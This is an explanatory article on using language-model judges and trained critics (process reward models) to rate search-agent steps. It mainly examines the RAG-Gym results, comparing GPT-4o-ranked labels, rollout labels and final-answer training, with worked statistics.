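# Language models as judges of search steps, and the reuse of trained reward models across language models

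## What are process rewards, judges and verifiers?

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by sending queries to a search engine, reading the documents that come back, and deciding whether to search again or answer. Hard questions take several rounds, and improving the agent requires knowing which rounds helped. People can rate the steps, but that is slow and expensive, so developers often have a second language model do it. This section defines the terms needed to discuss whether the second model's ratings are reliable and, as a separate question, whether a rating model built around one agent still works on another.

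### A search agent at work

In a case study from *Think Big, Search Small* (Cai, Zhao and Li, 2026), an agent is asked to name the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton. This is a two-hop question, meaning the answer to one lookup supplies the subject of the next. The agent has to find the earl's father, Alexander Montgomerie, and then Alexander's mother, Margaret Montgomerie.

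Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2025) formalize the setting in *Supervising the search process produces reliable and generalizable information-seeking agents*. Their software framework is called RAG-Gym, after retrieval-augmented generation, the practice of giving a language model documents to answer from. The agent's state consists of the question and the history of past queries, each with the documents it returned. At each step, the agent either issues a new query, which is added to the history with the documents it returns, or gives a final answer, which ends the episode. The whole sequence from question to answer is a trajectory, and the language model that chooses the actions is the actor.

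The final answer is the easiest part of a search to grade. An outcome reward gives every query zero and scores the final answer by how well it matches a reference answer. A process reward scores an intermediate step, such as a single query given the history so far.

Two imagined trajectories show what the outcome reward misses. In one, the actor searches for "Eglinton castle history" and gets pages about a building, but still answers "Margaret Montgomerie" because the name appeared in its training text. The answer earns full marks, so training on that reward reinforces a useless query. In the other, the actor correctly searches for the father of the 7th Earl and reads that he was Alexander Montgomerie, but then names Alexander's wife instead of his mother. The answer earns zero, and the good query gets no credit. Xiong and colleagues base their argument for process rewards on these two failures.

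In experiments, models sometimes answer from memory. Cai and colleagues dropped 256 of their 4,125 test questions because their agent answered them without sending a query. They also did not let a frontier model such as DeepSeek write the final answers, because its training data might have included the test questions, and a correct answer would then be weak evidence that the search had worked. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) examines 34 cases in which a system answered correctly although its searches had missed part of the evidence. In 8 of them, the answer appeared nowhere in the retrieved text.

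A search step can return accurate documents and still be a bad step, because its quality depends on whether it finds information still needed to answer the question. In the failed run that Cai and colleagues report, a small model in charge of the plan asked for the earl's mother instead of his father. The search answered correctly, the next search built on that answer, and the agent ended at the wrong woman, Helenor Hay.

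*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests the value of crediting individual search steps. Under an outcome reward, two trajectories can both earn zero even though one of them found part of the evidence. The paper's training method compares several attempts at the same question, so when all attempts tie, the outcome reward provides no training signal. Adding credit for each search that brought in new evidence raised a small model's average answer score over seven benchmarks from 51.25 to 54.34. When the credits were shuffled among searches, so that the total stayed the same but the wrong searches received it, the score was 52.22. About two thirds of the gain therefore depended on crediting the right step. This method needs questions with the supporting passages marked in advance, which questions from real users do not have.

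### Where step labels come from

Without marked passages, someone or something has to label the steps. Researchers have used people, rollouts and judge models.

People made the first step labels, for mathematics problems. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, collected 9,856 of these labels on grade-school problems. Feedback on steps and feedback on answers led to similar rates of wrong final answers, but step feedback led to better reasoning. Among solutions with a correct answer, at least 12.4% contained a bad step when training rewarded final answers directly, against 3.8% for the best method that used step feedback. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected a much larger set of 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to harder problems. Labellers marked each step positive, negative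 or neutral. A model trained on these labels was clearly better at picking out correct solutions than one trained on final answers alone. In December of the same year, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, did without human labellers.

Their replacement was the rollout label. A model (the "completer") continues from a given step several times, and a program counts how often it reaches the right answer. Suppose the completer continues eight times from just after the query about the earl's father, and six of those continuations reach the right answer, Margaret Montgomerie. The soft label is 6/8, or 0.75, and the hard label is 1 because at least one continuation succeeded. Wang and colleagues checked 160 steps by hand and found that hard labels from four continuations were right 86% of the time. Accuracy fell with more continuations, which they attributed to false positives, since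 a bad step gets more chances to reach the right answer.

In search, an obvious source of false positives is the memory of the model that completes the rollout. A model that already remembers Margaret Montgomerie will reach her from the castle query too, so the useless step gets the same label as the good one. Rollout labels therefore depend partly on which model completes the rollout.

A judge label comes from a general-purpose language model that reads the question, the history, the candidate steps and written criteria, then identifies the better steps. It needs no continuations or reference answer, so its quality depends on the judge. In mathematics, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares all three sources of labels on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in worked solutions. Human labels gave the best results from the least data,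 judge labels came next, and rollout labels did worst despite having the largest dataset. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also describes labels from proof checkers and from running code, but a search query has no equivalent of a compiler.

### Judges and critics

From here on, a judge is a general-purpose model prompted to rate or rank another model's output, possibly after light tuning. A critic is a model trained specifically to score steps. The literature calls a critic that scores intermediate steps a process reward model (PRM). A judge or critic is a verifier when its output is used to accept, reject or choose among candidates.

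A judge's criteria can be changed with a new prompt, whereas changing a critic's requires new training data. A critic can be small enough to run on ten candidates at every step. However, *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) summarises the ProcessBench results as showing that trained PRMs do worse than prompted language models on material unlike their training data. The two categories also overlap. Zheng and colleagues describe critics that write a critique before giving a number, and a judge's verdicts are often used as a critic's training labels, as in RAG-Gym.

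Judges also have a large role outside search. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists comparing models, supplying rewards for reinforcement learning, and selecting synthetic training data. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that judges and learned reward models make feedback possible on tasks that have no exact check, but that their scores are only proxies for what the developer wants.

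A verifier can score candidates or rank them, and the scores do not always agree with the rankings. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes pointwise judging, which rates one candidate at a time, usually with a number; pairwise judging, which picks the better of two; and listwise judging, which puts the whole set in order. A judge may give candidate A a 5 and candidate B a 4, then pick B when comparing them directly. It may also pick A over B and B over C, but not A over C.

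*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured the mismatch by having two small OpenAI models judge the same 29 pairs of responses fifty times each. On average, 13.6% of the pairwise verdicts went against the judge's own majority. The separate scores for the two sets of responses differed by only 0.19 points out of ten for one judge and 0.36 for the other, too little to establish that either set was better. This was a deliberately hard test, since the pairs were close in quality by design, and both models are now old. But candidate queries that one actor proposes in the same state are likely to be close in quality too.

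A critic can also be trained pointwise, to predict the probability that a step is good, or pairwise, to give the better of two steps the higher score. Pairwise training is enough for choosing among candidates in one state, but it gives no natural cut-off for accepting or rejecting a step on its own, since adding 5 to every score in a state would change none of the comparisons.

### Best-of-N

The simplest way to use a verifier is to sample N candidates from the actor and keep the one the verifier scores highest. Suppose an actor gets a question right 20% of the time, and its attempts are independent. Ten attempts will include at least one right answer with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. A verifier that chose at random would leave the success rate at 20%. A perfect verifier would raise it to 89%, which is the limit for any verifier here because it can only choose among the actor's attempts.

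Best-of-N can apply to whole answers or to each step. Lightman and colleagues sampled complete solutions and scored each by multiplying the critic's probabilities that its individual steps were correct. Wang and colleagues used the lowest step score instead, so one bad step gives the whole solution a low score. Xiong and colleagues select at every step. The actor proposes ten possible actions, the critic scores them, and the agent carries out only the highest-scoring one. This steers the search as it runs, but the critic has to rate a query before its results are known, and a bad choice stays in the history. It is not obvious which version is better. Uesato and colleagues tried step-by-step selection in early experiments on mathematics and got final-answer error rates 1 to 2 points higher than with selection among whole solutions.

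### How to measure a verifier

Rankings are usually evaluated by pairwise agreement, the share of pairs on which the judge and a human prefer the same candidate. Guessing gives 50% if ties are not allowed. Ties change the number a good deal. *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional-support systems, cites agreement between two humans of about 63% when ties count as a verdict and 81% when they are left out. A judge that scores 80% with ties left out may therefore be close to the human level, though well short of perfect agreement.

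Some studies correct for chance with Cohen's kappa, which is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. Yagubyan's two judges agreed on 76% of the items, but their kappa was only 0.51, because they would have agreed on about half by chance.

For accept-or-reject decisions, everything comes from a table of four counts. These are made up:

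| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is correct | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Output is wrong | 16 | 24 | 40 |

- **Precision** is the share of accepted outputs that are correct: 54 of 70, or 77%.
- **Recall** is the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts: 54 of 60, or 90%. The **true positive rate** is the same number under another name.
- The **true negative rate** is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier rejects: 24 of 40, or 60%.
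- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 83%.

A verifier can have a high F1 even if it never rejects a wrong output. If 60 of a hundred outputs are correct, a verifier that accepts all hundred has a precision of 60%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 75%, but its true negative rate is zero because it accepts all 40 incorrect outputs.

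Precision also depends on the actor. If the verifier's true positive rate stays at 90% and its true negative rate at 60%, but a weaker actor produces only 20 correct outputs in a hundred, the verifier accepts 18 correct outputs and 32 wrong ones. Its precision drops from 77% to 36%.

In question-answering studies, "F1" can also mean the word overlap between an answer and the reference. If the answer is "Lady Margaret Montgomerie" and the reference is "Margaret Montgomerie", word precision is 2/3 and word recall is 1, so the F1 score is 0.8. Exact match, a stricter measure, gives the same answer zero. The answer scores of Huang and colleagues above and the F1 figures that Xiong and colleagues report both measure word overlap.

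### Reliability and transfer

One question is whether a strong general-purpose model can judge search steps reliably, preferring the steps a careful human would prefer and catching the bad ones. The other is whether a critic transfers, meaning it still picks good steps or answers when they come from an actor whose output it wasn't trained on. RAG-Gym involves both questions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, judges the steps, and a critic trained on steps from a Llama model also chooses actions for an actor from a different company.

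A yes to one is not a yes to the other. Careful labels can produce a critic that works poorly on a new actor, because the new actor phrases things differently and makes mistakes that the training set never contained. Wang and colleagues may have seen this happen. The critic they trained on rollout labels did better on their models' solutions than one trained on the human labels of Lightman and colleagues, and part of their explanation is that the human labels describe solutions written by GPT-4. (Their own dataset was also four times larger, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.)

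A critic that has learned only to prefer queries naming a particular person over vague ones will help almost any actor that tends to write vague queries, even if the judge that labelled its training pairs is close to guessing on the hard ones. The critic transfers to other actors despite the weak judge, but the judge's mistakes transfer with it.

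## How does a judge's ranking of search steps become a trained critic?

In RAG-Gym, Xiong and colleagues use GPT-4o only to collect training data. GPT-4o ranks actions proposed by a small untuned agent, and a critic learns to reproduce the rankings. At test time, the critic chooses the agent's actions without GPT-4o. The researchers use known correct answers to select which of GPT-4o's rankings the critic learns from.

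### Collecting the rankings

The agent runs on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with eight billion parameters. Xiong and colleagues gave it 1,000 training questions from either HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one Wikipedia article, or MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams.

At each state, the actor proposes several actions. GPT-4o reads the question, the history and the proposals, and ranks the proposals from best to worst. This ranking is a prediction about which query will help. The agent carries out the top-ranked action and adds the new documents to the history, and the process repeats until the agent answers. The agent never carries out the lower-ranked actions, so the data don't show where they would have led.

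GPT-4o ranks by three criteria. The queries below are invented, for the question about the paternal grandmother of the 7th Earl of Eglinton.

| Criterion | What GPT-4o checks | Good query | Bad query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Whether the history already holds enough to answer | "mother of Alexander Montgomerie", when no document has named her | The same query, after a document has named her |
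| Utility | Whether the query is precise and brings the answer closer | "father of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton" | "Montgomerie family" |
| Non-redundancy | Whether the query asks for something new | "mother of Alexander Montgomerie", once the agent knows he is the father | "who was the 7th Earl's father?", at the same point |

The critic learns when to stop searching from how the judge ranks answering against further queries. The judge should rank answering below a useful query until there is enough evidence to answer the question, and above any further query after that.

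The criteria can conflict. If the first search for the father returned only pages about a different earl, a reworded version of the same query is partly redundant but may be the most useful next search. GPT-4o has to weigh both criteria in a single ranking, and the critic is trained only on the resulting order.

Xiong and colleagues asked for rankings instead of scores to keep the judgements consistent. Scores work as labels only if a 7 means the same thing for a query about a Scottish earl as for one about a drug's side effects. A ranking only requires the judge to compare proposals within one state. The drawback is that even when all the proposals in a state are useless, the least useless one enters the data as the preferred action.

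### The answer filter

When a run ends, a program compares the agent's answer with the reference answer, and Xiong and colleagues keep the trajectory only if the answer is correct. The project page for the revised version, *RAG-Gym*, lists the true answer as the outcome source whether the critic's step labels come from GPT-4o, Llama or rollouts. The method therefore needs questions with known answers, even though the judge can rank a step without those answers.

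The filter removes some of the judge's mistakes by discarding every ranking from a run that ends in a wrong answer. If GPT-4o ranks a query about the earl's mother above one about his father and the run ends at the wrong woman, the filter drops that ranking, along with any good ones from the same run. A bad ranking survives if the run still ends in the right answer. For example, GPT-4o might rank "Montgomerie family" above the precise query, but the agent recovers two steps later, or the actor might answer from memory despite a bad ranking. In both cases, the critic trains on the bad ranking.

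Filtering also reduces the share of hard questions in the training data. Suppose half of the 1,000 questions are easy and half are hard, and the agent gets 70% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones right. Filtering then keeps 350 easy trajectories and 100 hard ones, so hard questions fall from half of the data to 22%. As a result, the critic trains least on the kind of question where the untuned agent most needs help.

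### From pairs to a score

Each ranking yields pairs of actions from the same state s: a preferred action a+ and a rejected action a−. The critic is a language model that outputs a single number, r(s, a), for an action in a state. Training adjusts it to lower the average of this loss over all pairs:

L = −log σ(r(s, a+) − r(s, a−)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The loss depends only on the margin, which is the preferred action's score minus the rejected one's. If the critic gives the preferred query a 2 and the rejected query a 1, the margin is 1, σ(1) is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the margin is −1, σ(−1) is 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. A correct margin of 3 gives a loss of only 0.05, so widening it further reduces the loss very little. Wrongly ordered pairs affect the critic's training more, because the slope of the loss is 0.73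 in magnitude at a margin of −1 and 0.27 at a margin of 1.

The value σ(margin) is the critic's estimate of the probability that GPT-4o prefers a+. This matters when the judge is inconsistent. Suppose that, among pairs the critic cannot otherwise tell apart, GPT-4o prefers the more specific query three times out of four. If m is the margin in favour of the specific query, the expected loss is

−0.75 log σ(m) − 0.25 log σ(−m)

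which is lowest where σ(m) = 0.75, at m = ln 3, or about 1.1. A critic trained to that point will choose the specific query every time, although GPT-4o did so only three times in four. If the specific query really is better, the critic is now more reliable than its teacher on these pairs.

Given enough similar pairs, training can average out random errors in the rankings, but not a consistent bias. If GPT-4o preferred longer queries regardless of content, the critic would learn to prefer them too, and the loss would not penalize that preference. The answer filter would help only when the longer queries led to wrong answers.

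### Choosing actions with the critic

At test time, the agent and critic work through each question as follows:

1. Start with the question and an empty history.
2. Sample N = 10 candidate actions from the actor at temperature 1.0.
3. Compute the critic's score r(s, a) for each candidate.
4. Carry out the candidate with the highest score and drop the other nine.
5. If it was a query, add the query and its documents to the history and return to step 2. If it was an answer, stop.

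Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At 1.0, the actor samples from its probabilities without sharpening them, which gives the critic some variety to choose from. At temperature zero, all ten candidates would be essentially the same, so the critic would have no effect.

A run with three queries and an answer needs forty samples from the actor and forty scores from the critic, but only three searches, because the agent never sends the rejected queries. Ranking the candidates with GPT-4o instead would require a call to a much larger model at all four steps of every question. Training the critic limits those calls to data collection, which happens once.

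### Training the actor on the same pairs

The pairs can also train the actor directly. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability that the actor produces a+ in state s by minimizing the loss −log π(a+ | s), where π(a+ | s) is that probability. The loss does not include a−. If the actor often writes "Montgomerie family", SFT makes that query less likely only indirectly, by making a different query more likely.

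Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses both actions. Its loss has the same form as the critic's, but with the score r(s, a) replaced by

β log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s))

where π_ref is the untuned actor and β is a constant that sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from it. In effect, the actor becomes its own critic: an action's score is how much more likely the actor has become to take it. Before training, the two models are identical, every score is zero and each pair costs 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of a+ and halves that of a−. The margin is then 0.1 × (ln 2 + ln 2), or 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.63.

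SFT and DPO change the actor's weights, so they require either access to those weights or a developer who offers tuning as a service. A separate critic needs only the actor's text, so it can work with a closed model. Xiong and colleagues tried pairing a critic with GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI's smaller version of GPT-4o. Tuning, however, adds no computation at test time, because the actor goes back to proposing one action per step.

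Developers can also combine a tuned actor with a trained critic. The model card *CoT HotpotQA DPO* describes one of the tuned Llama actors from RAG-Gym, released as an adapter, a set of additional weights that users load on top of the original model. Users can run the actor alone or have "the matching PRM critic" choose among its candidates.

Other work on search agents has mostly used process rewards to train the actor. *Process vs. Outcome Reward* (2025) introduces ReasonRAG, an agent trained with separate rewards for writing queries, extracting evidence and writing the answer. ReasonRAG did better on five benchmarks than Search-R1, a search agent trained by reinforcement learning on final answers, and used 5,000 training instances where Search-R1 used 90,000. An instance with rewards for its steps takes more work to produce than a question with an answer, so ReasonRAG saves less work than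 the 18-fold difference suggests.

*ProRAG* (2026) trains a critic first and then uses it to train the actor in two stages. In the warm-up, the actor learns from good trajectories selected by the critic. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward that combines the critic's assessment of each step with the result of the final answer. If a critic overrates vague queries, RAG-Gym's test-time selection can only choose them from the ten candidates the actor produced, whereas reinforcement learning trains the actor to produce more vague queries. The reward for the final answer counteracts this when those queries lead to failure.

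### How much the critic helped

In the February 2025 version of RAG-Gym, Xiong and colleagues tested the critic with two main agent designs, both running on Llama-3.1-8B. In ReAct, a widely used design, the model writes a short thought before each action. ReSearch, their own design, drafts an answer first and then searches for whatever the draft lacks.

| Agent | Average F1 without critic | Average F1 with critic | Gain |
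|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 44.96 | 56.47 | 11.51 |
| ReSearch | 54.74 | 62.41 | 7.67 |

The averages cover four test sets, using accuracy for MedQA because it is multiple-choice. The critic helped the weaker design more, and ReAct with a critic scored slightly higher than ReSearch without one. For an agent this size, choosing well among ordinary proposals improved the average about as much as a better prompt did.

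These gains come from comparing an agent that samples ten actions per step with one that takes a single action, so the sampling could in principle explain some of them. The *RAG-Gym* project page controls for this with a "random" critic that picks among the candidates by chance.

| Test set | Random choice | Critic trained on GPT-4o's rankings | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (F1) | 42.83 | 56.84 | 14.01 |
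| 2WikiMultihopQA (F1) | 42.00 | 57.94 | 15.94 |
| Bamboogle (F1) | 47.86 | 63.15 | 15.29 |
| MedQA (accuracy) | 68.26 | 71.96 | 3.70 |

Sampling alone does not explain the improvement. The critic also improved results on 2WikiMultihopQA and Bamboogle, two multi-hop sets that supplied no training questions, and the gains there were at least as large as on HotpotQA. Exact matches on Bamboogle rose from 48 to 64, which is a large gain, but the set has only 125 questions, so chance could account for a good deal of the increase.

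The gain on MedQA, where random choice already scored 68%, was much smaller. One likely reason is that the questions are multiple-choice and the actor already has extensive medical knowledge, so a better search changes fewer answers.

Training the critic on just 250 samples brought significant gains on the three multi-hop sets, and further samples added less and less. This is consistent with the critic mostly learning a few general habits, such as naming the person and not repeating a search, but these results can't establish what it learned.

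### What the revised version changed

The revised version treats the critic as one of three ways to improve an agent, along with prompting and tuning the actor. Its new agent design, Re²Search, makes the idea behind ReSearch more explicit. The agent writes its reasoning and a provisional answer, identifies the statements that the retrieved documents do not support, and turns those into queries. In the running example, it might write that Alexander's mother was Margaret Montgomerie, find that no retrieved document supports this, and search for that claim.

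For tuning, Xiong and colleagues added proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method in which the actor keeps generating new actions during training and learns from their rewards. DPO and PPO generally beat SFT, and DPO did best. The full agent, Re²Search++, combines the new design, a DPO-tuned actor and the critic. Its HotpotQA results make it possible to compare the parts:

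| Agent on HotpotQA | F1 |
|---|---|
| ReAct, untuned | 41.09 |
| Re²Search, untuned | 44.91 |
| Re²Search with DPO | 55.22 |
| Re²Search with critic | 56.84 |
| Re²Search++ (DPO and critic) | 60.19 |

DPO alone adds 10.3 points to the untuned Re²Search agent, and the critic alone adds 11.9. Together they add 15.3, well below the 22.2-point sum of their separate gains. This would be expected if both learn similar preferences, because the tuned actor would then propose fewer of the queries that the critic rejects. The critic still adds 5 points after DPO tuning.

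Re²Search++ also beat most recent agents trained on final answers, including Search-R1, by 3.2% to 11.6% in average F1. These gains are relative, so against an agent scoring 55, they would mean a score between 56.8 and 61.4. *RAG-Gym* emphasises that the rival methods typically need thousands of training questions and that its own agent did particularly well on sets outside its training data, such as Bamboogle. But Re²Search++ used GPT-4o, a much stronger model than the actor, to rank its training steps, and it samples ten candidates at every step when it runs. Training on final answers requires neither, so the comparison is good evidence that the full system works but does not isolate the value of rewarding steps instead of answers.

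## Do the rankings agree with human experts, and do they beat rollout labels?

Xiong and colleagues also kept the agent the same and changed only the source of the critic's labels. For MedQA, four domain experts annotated 200 of the 1,000 training questions, and the critics learned from labels on the other 800. The critic trained on GPT-4o's rankings agreed with the experts 85.85% of the time, against 71.03% for a critic trained on rollout labels. The agent also gave its best answers with this critic on all four test sets. But on MedQA, the only set with expert labels, the improvement in answers is small enough that chance could account for much of it.

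### The expert comparison

The *RAG-Gym* project page gives results for five sources of labels. The third column below corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does, with chance agreement set at 50%, so guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1.

| Source of the critic's labels | Agreement with experts | Corrected for chance | MedQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's rankings | 85.85% | 0.72 | 71.96% |
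| Rollouts | 71.03% | 0.42 | 68.34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B's rankings | 65.99% | 0.32 | 68.50% |
| None (random choice) | 50.00% | 0 | 68.26% |
| Final answers only | not measured | not measured | 66.77% |

The 14.8-point gap between GPT-4o's labels and rollout labels is too large to be due to chance in a small sample. Even if each of the 200 questions supplied only one comparison, the standard error would be about 4 points. For the 5-point gap between rollouts and Llama, it would be 4.6 points, so it is unclear whether rollout labels or Llama's labels are closer to the experts'.

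The trained critic agreed with the experts on 85.85% of pairs, and GPT-4o's own agreement could be higher or lower. Suppose the critic matches GPT-4o's preference on 90% of pairs, and their disagreements are unrelated to which of the two is right. GPT-4o would then need to agree with the experts on about 95% of pairs to produce the critic's 86%. But training can also average out a judge's random errors, in which case GPT-4o would agree with the experts less often than the critic does. The test therefore shows that GPT-4o's rankings are good training data for medical questions, but not necessarily that GPT-4o judges any single step reliably.

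Whether 86% is good also depends on how often the experts agree with one another, which *RAG-Gym* does not report. If two medical experts agreed on 81% of pairs, the figure *MindTailor* cites for a different task, and made independent mistakes at the same rate, each would be right about 89% of the time. A perfect critic would then agree with a single expert on only about 89% of pairs, so 86% would be close to the limit. If the experts almost always agreed, the critic would be wrong on about one pair in seven.

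### Are the MedQA gains larger than chance?

The MedQA test set has 1,273 questions. The accuracy of an agent that gets about 70% of them right has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,273), or 1.3 percentage points. The difference in accuracy between two such agents has a standard error of about 1.8 points if their errors are independent. The table compares the agent using the GPT-4o-labelled critic with each alternative, including the untuned agent with no critic, which scored 70.23%.

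| Alternative | Gain in points | Gain in questions | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic trained on final answers | 5.19 | 66 | 2.8 |
| Random choice | 3.70 | 47 | 2.0 |
| Critic trained on rollouts | 3.62 | 46 | 2.0 |
| Critic trained on Llama's rankings | 3.46 | 44 | 1.9 |
| No critic | 1.73 | 22 | 1.0 |

A gain of two standard errors is about the smallest that researchers usually accept as more than chance. These figures are somewhat pessimistic because all the agents answered the same questions, and a smaller gap can show a real difference between two agents that share most of their right and wrong answers. The gain over rollouts is therefore probably real. The 22-question gain over having no critic is still doubtful, because it would pass the usual 5% test only if the two agents' results differed on about 125 questions or fewer.

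The agent with no critic did better than random choice among ten candidates, probably because the high sampling temperature produces more bad candidates. A critic has to make up that loss before it can improve on the agent without one. The agent without a critic also beat random choice on HotpotQA, by about 2 points. On MedQA, the agent did worse with each of the critics trained on rollouts, on Llama's rankings and on final answers than with no critic.

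The rollout critic also agreed with the experts on 71% of pairs, yet oddly gained only one question over random choice. If candidate quality and critic scores both follow bell curves, the GPT-4o-labelled critic's 86% agreement corresponds to a correlation of 0.90 between score and quality, and the rollout critic's 71% to a correlation of 0.61. The average quality of the top-scored candidate out of ten rises in proportion to that correlation, so the rollout critic should have gained about two thirds as much over random choice as the GPT-4o-labelled critic, or 2.5 points instead of 0.1. Sampling error could explain the shortfall, which is about 1.3 standard errors. Or the rollout critic may have agreed with the experts mostly on pairs that made no difference to the answer, such as two queries that would both have found the right page.

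### The same comparison on multi-hop questions

No experts checked the steps on the other three test sets, but the critics made far more difference there. The table gives F1 scores for the answers.

| Source of the critic's labels | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's rankings | 56.84 | 57.94 | 63.15 |
| Final answers only | 53.35 | 55.59 | 57.46 |
| Rollouts | 51.85 | 49.57 | 56.05 |
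| Llama-3.1-8B's rankings | 51.74 | 48.22 | 54.36 |
| None (random choice) | 42.83 | 42.00 | 47.86 |

A critic trained on GPT-4o's labels beats one trained on rollout labels by 5.0, 8.4 and 7.1 points. The judge's strength matters, since replacing GPT-4o with Llama-3.1-8B lowers the score by 5 to 10 points and leaves the critic slightly behind the one trained on rollout labels. Llama is also the model behind the actor, so here it ranks its own proposals. Its rankings still beat random choice by 6 to 9 points, so an eight-billion-parameter model can identify some of its own bad queries when comparing them with better ones.

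The comparison has only two judges, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, which is too small to establish how strong a judge has to be. The two also differ in size, training data and developer. A judge somewhat weaker than GPT-4o might do just as well, or a stronger one might add several more points.

The critic trained only on final answers did surprisingly well. It achieved 75% of the GPT-4o-labelled critic's gain over random choice on HotpotQA, 85% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 63% on Bamboogle. The gap between the two critics on 2WikiMultihopQA is only 2.4 points, which could be due to chance, since even with a thousand test questions each score would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. The answer-trained critic also had a higher F1 than the rollout critic on all three sets, though the rollout critic had more exact matches on Bamboogle (61 of 125 questions, against 54). Labelling steps therefore did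 not help by itself. Step labels from GPT-4o did better than answer labels, but those from rollouts or a small judge mostly did worse.

### Why rollout labels mislead in search

Xiong and colleagues blame false positives, in which a useless search step is labeled as good because the actor can still answer correctly from memory. In mathematics, where rollout labels originated, the final answer is better evidence of a step's quality because a wrong line usually spoils the lines that follow.

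A hypothetical example shows how serious this is on an exam like MedQA. Suppose an actor answers correctly 68% of the time after a useless query and 75% of the time after a useful one. With four continuations, the probability that at least one succeeds after the useless query is 1 − 0.32^4, or 99%, so nearly every step gets a hard label of 1. Soft labels preserve the 7-point difference, but with eight continuations each label has a standard error of about 16 points, more than twice the difference. Making the difference twice its standard error would take about 330 continuations from each query. If the actor had less medical knowledge, and a useful query raised its success rate from 30% to 60%, 20 continuations from each would be enough.

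In practice, a 68% success rate is an average over questions the actor nearly always gets right and questions it nearly always gets wrong. All the steps within any one of these questions get about the same rollout label, so the labels reflect the question's difficulty more than the step's quality.

The results roughly fit this explanation. On the three multi-hop sets, the rollout critic achieved between 47% and 64% of the GPT-4o-labelled critic's gain over random choice. On MedQA, where the actor depends least on its searches, it achieved 2%. (The MedQA figure is shaky, since the whole gain there is only 47 questions.)

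Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because labels based on final answers have the same flaw, yet the critic trained on them did better on the multi-hop sets. Rollouts also produce false negatives, because a good query gets a low label if most continuations go wrong later. A judge that reads the query itself avoids both problems if it can tell what information is still needed to answer the question.

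### ReasonRAG's gains from rollout labels

*Process vs. Outcome Reward* seems to point the other way. Its agent, ReasonRAG, learned from rollout labels alone and improved a great deal.

The researchers sampled 3,000 questions each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and PopQA, a set of simpler questions that need one lookup. GPT-4o acted as the search agent. At each point it could write a query, extract evidence from the retrieved documents or answer. A Monte Carlo tree search explored the alternatives: it grows a tree of possible steps and spends more of its effort on branches that have worked so far, while still trying some that it has rarely visited. The value of a step is

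Q = (1/k) × Σ vᵢ × α^(nᵢ)

where k is the number of continuations from the step, vᵢ is the F1 score of the answer that continuation i reaches, nᵢ is the total number of steps in that trajectory, and α is a constant no greater than 1 that penalises long trajectories.

The penalty removes one kind of false positive. If α is 0.9 and each query and the answer count as one step, a trajectory that searches for the earl's father, then for the father's mother, and then answers correctly earns 0.73 for its three steps. One that starts with "Montgomerie family" and then does the same earns 0.66 for its four. An ordinary rollout label would give both opening queries the full score, because both lead to the right answer. But the penalty makes the memory problem worse. An agent that remembers Margaret Montgomerie and answers at once earns 0.9 for its single step, more than it could earn by searching.

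After dropping pairs of identical steps and pairs whose values differed by less than 0.01, the researchers had 13,289 preference pairs from 4,603 questions. They used DPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on these pairs. They also trained the same model in other ways and tested every version on five question sets.

| Training of the 7B model | Training questions | Average F1 |
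|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.8 |
| SFT on the preferred steps | about 5,000 | 32.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | about 5,000 | 28.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | about 10,000 | 39.9 |
| DPO on the rollout-labelled pairs | about 5,000 | 42.3 |

Search-R1, with 90,000 training questions, scored 40.7.

The comparison between better and worse steps, which came from rollouts, seems to matter. SFT on the preferred steps alone left the small model slightly worse than no training. This is evidence against the explanation that the model simply learned to imitate GPT-4o, the better searcher that generated the steps.

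The advantage over training on final answers is harder to interpret. With 5,000 questions it is 13.4 points, but the model trained on final answers scored below the untrained one, which suggests that its training had failed or had barely begun to work. With 10,000 questions the advantage shrinks to 2.4 points. *Process vs. Outcome Reward* is good evidence that training on rollout-labelled pairs needs fewer questions, but much weaker evidence that it produces a better agent when there are many questions.

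None of this contradicts Xiong and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o's labels beat rollout labels, because ReasonRAG has no version trained on a judge's labels. Rollout labels also beat random choice in RAG-Gym, by 8 to 9 points on the multi-hop sets. The two studies differ on whether rollout labels beat final answers as a training signal, but they compare different things. Xiong and colleagues trained critics to choose among a fixed actor's proposals, whereas the ReasonRAG team trained the actor and compared its method with reinforcement learning.

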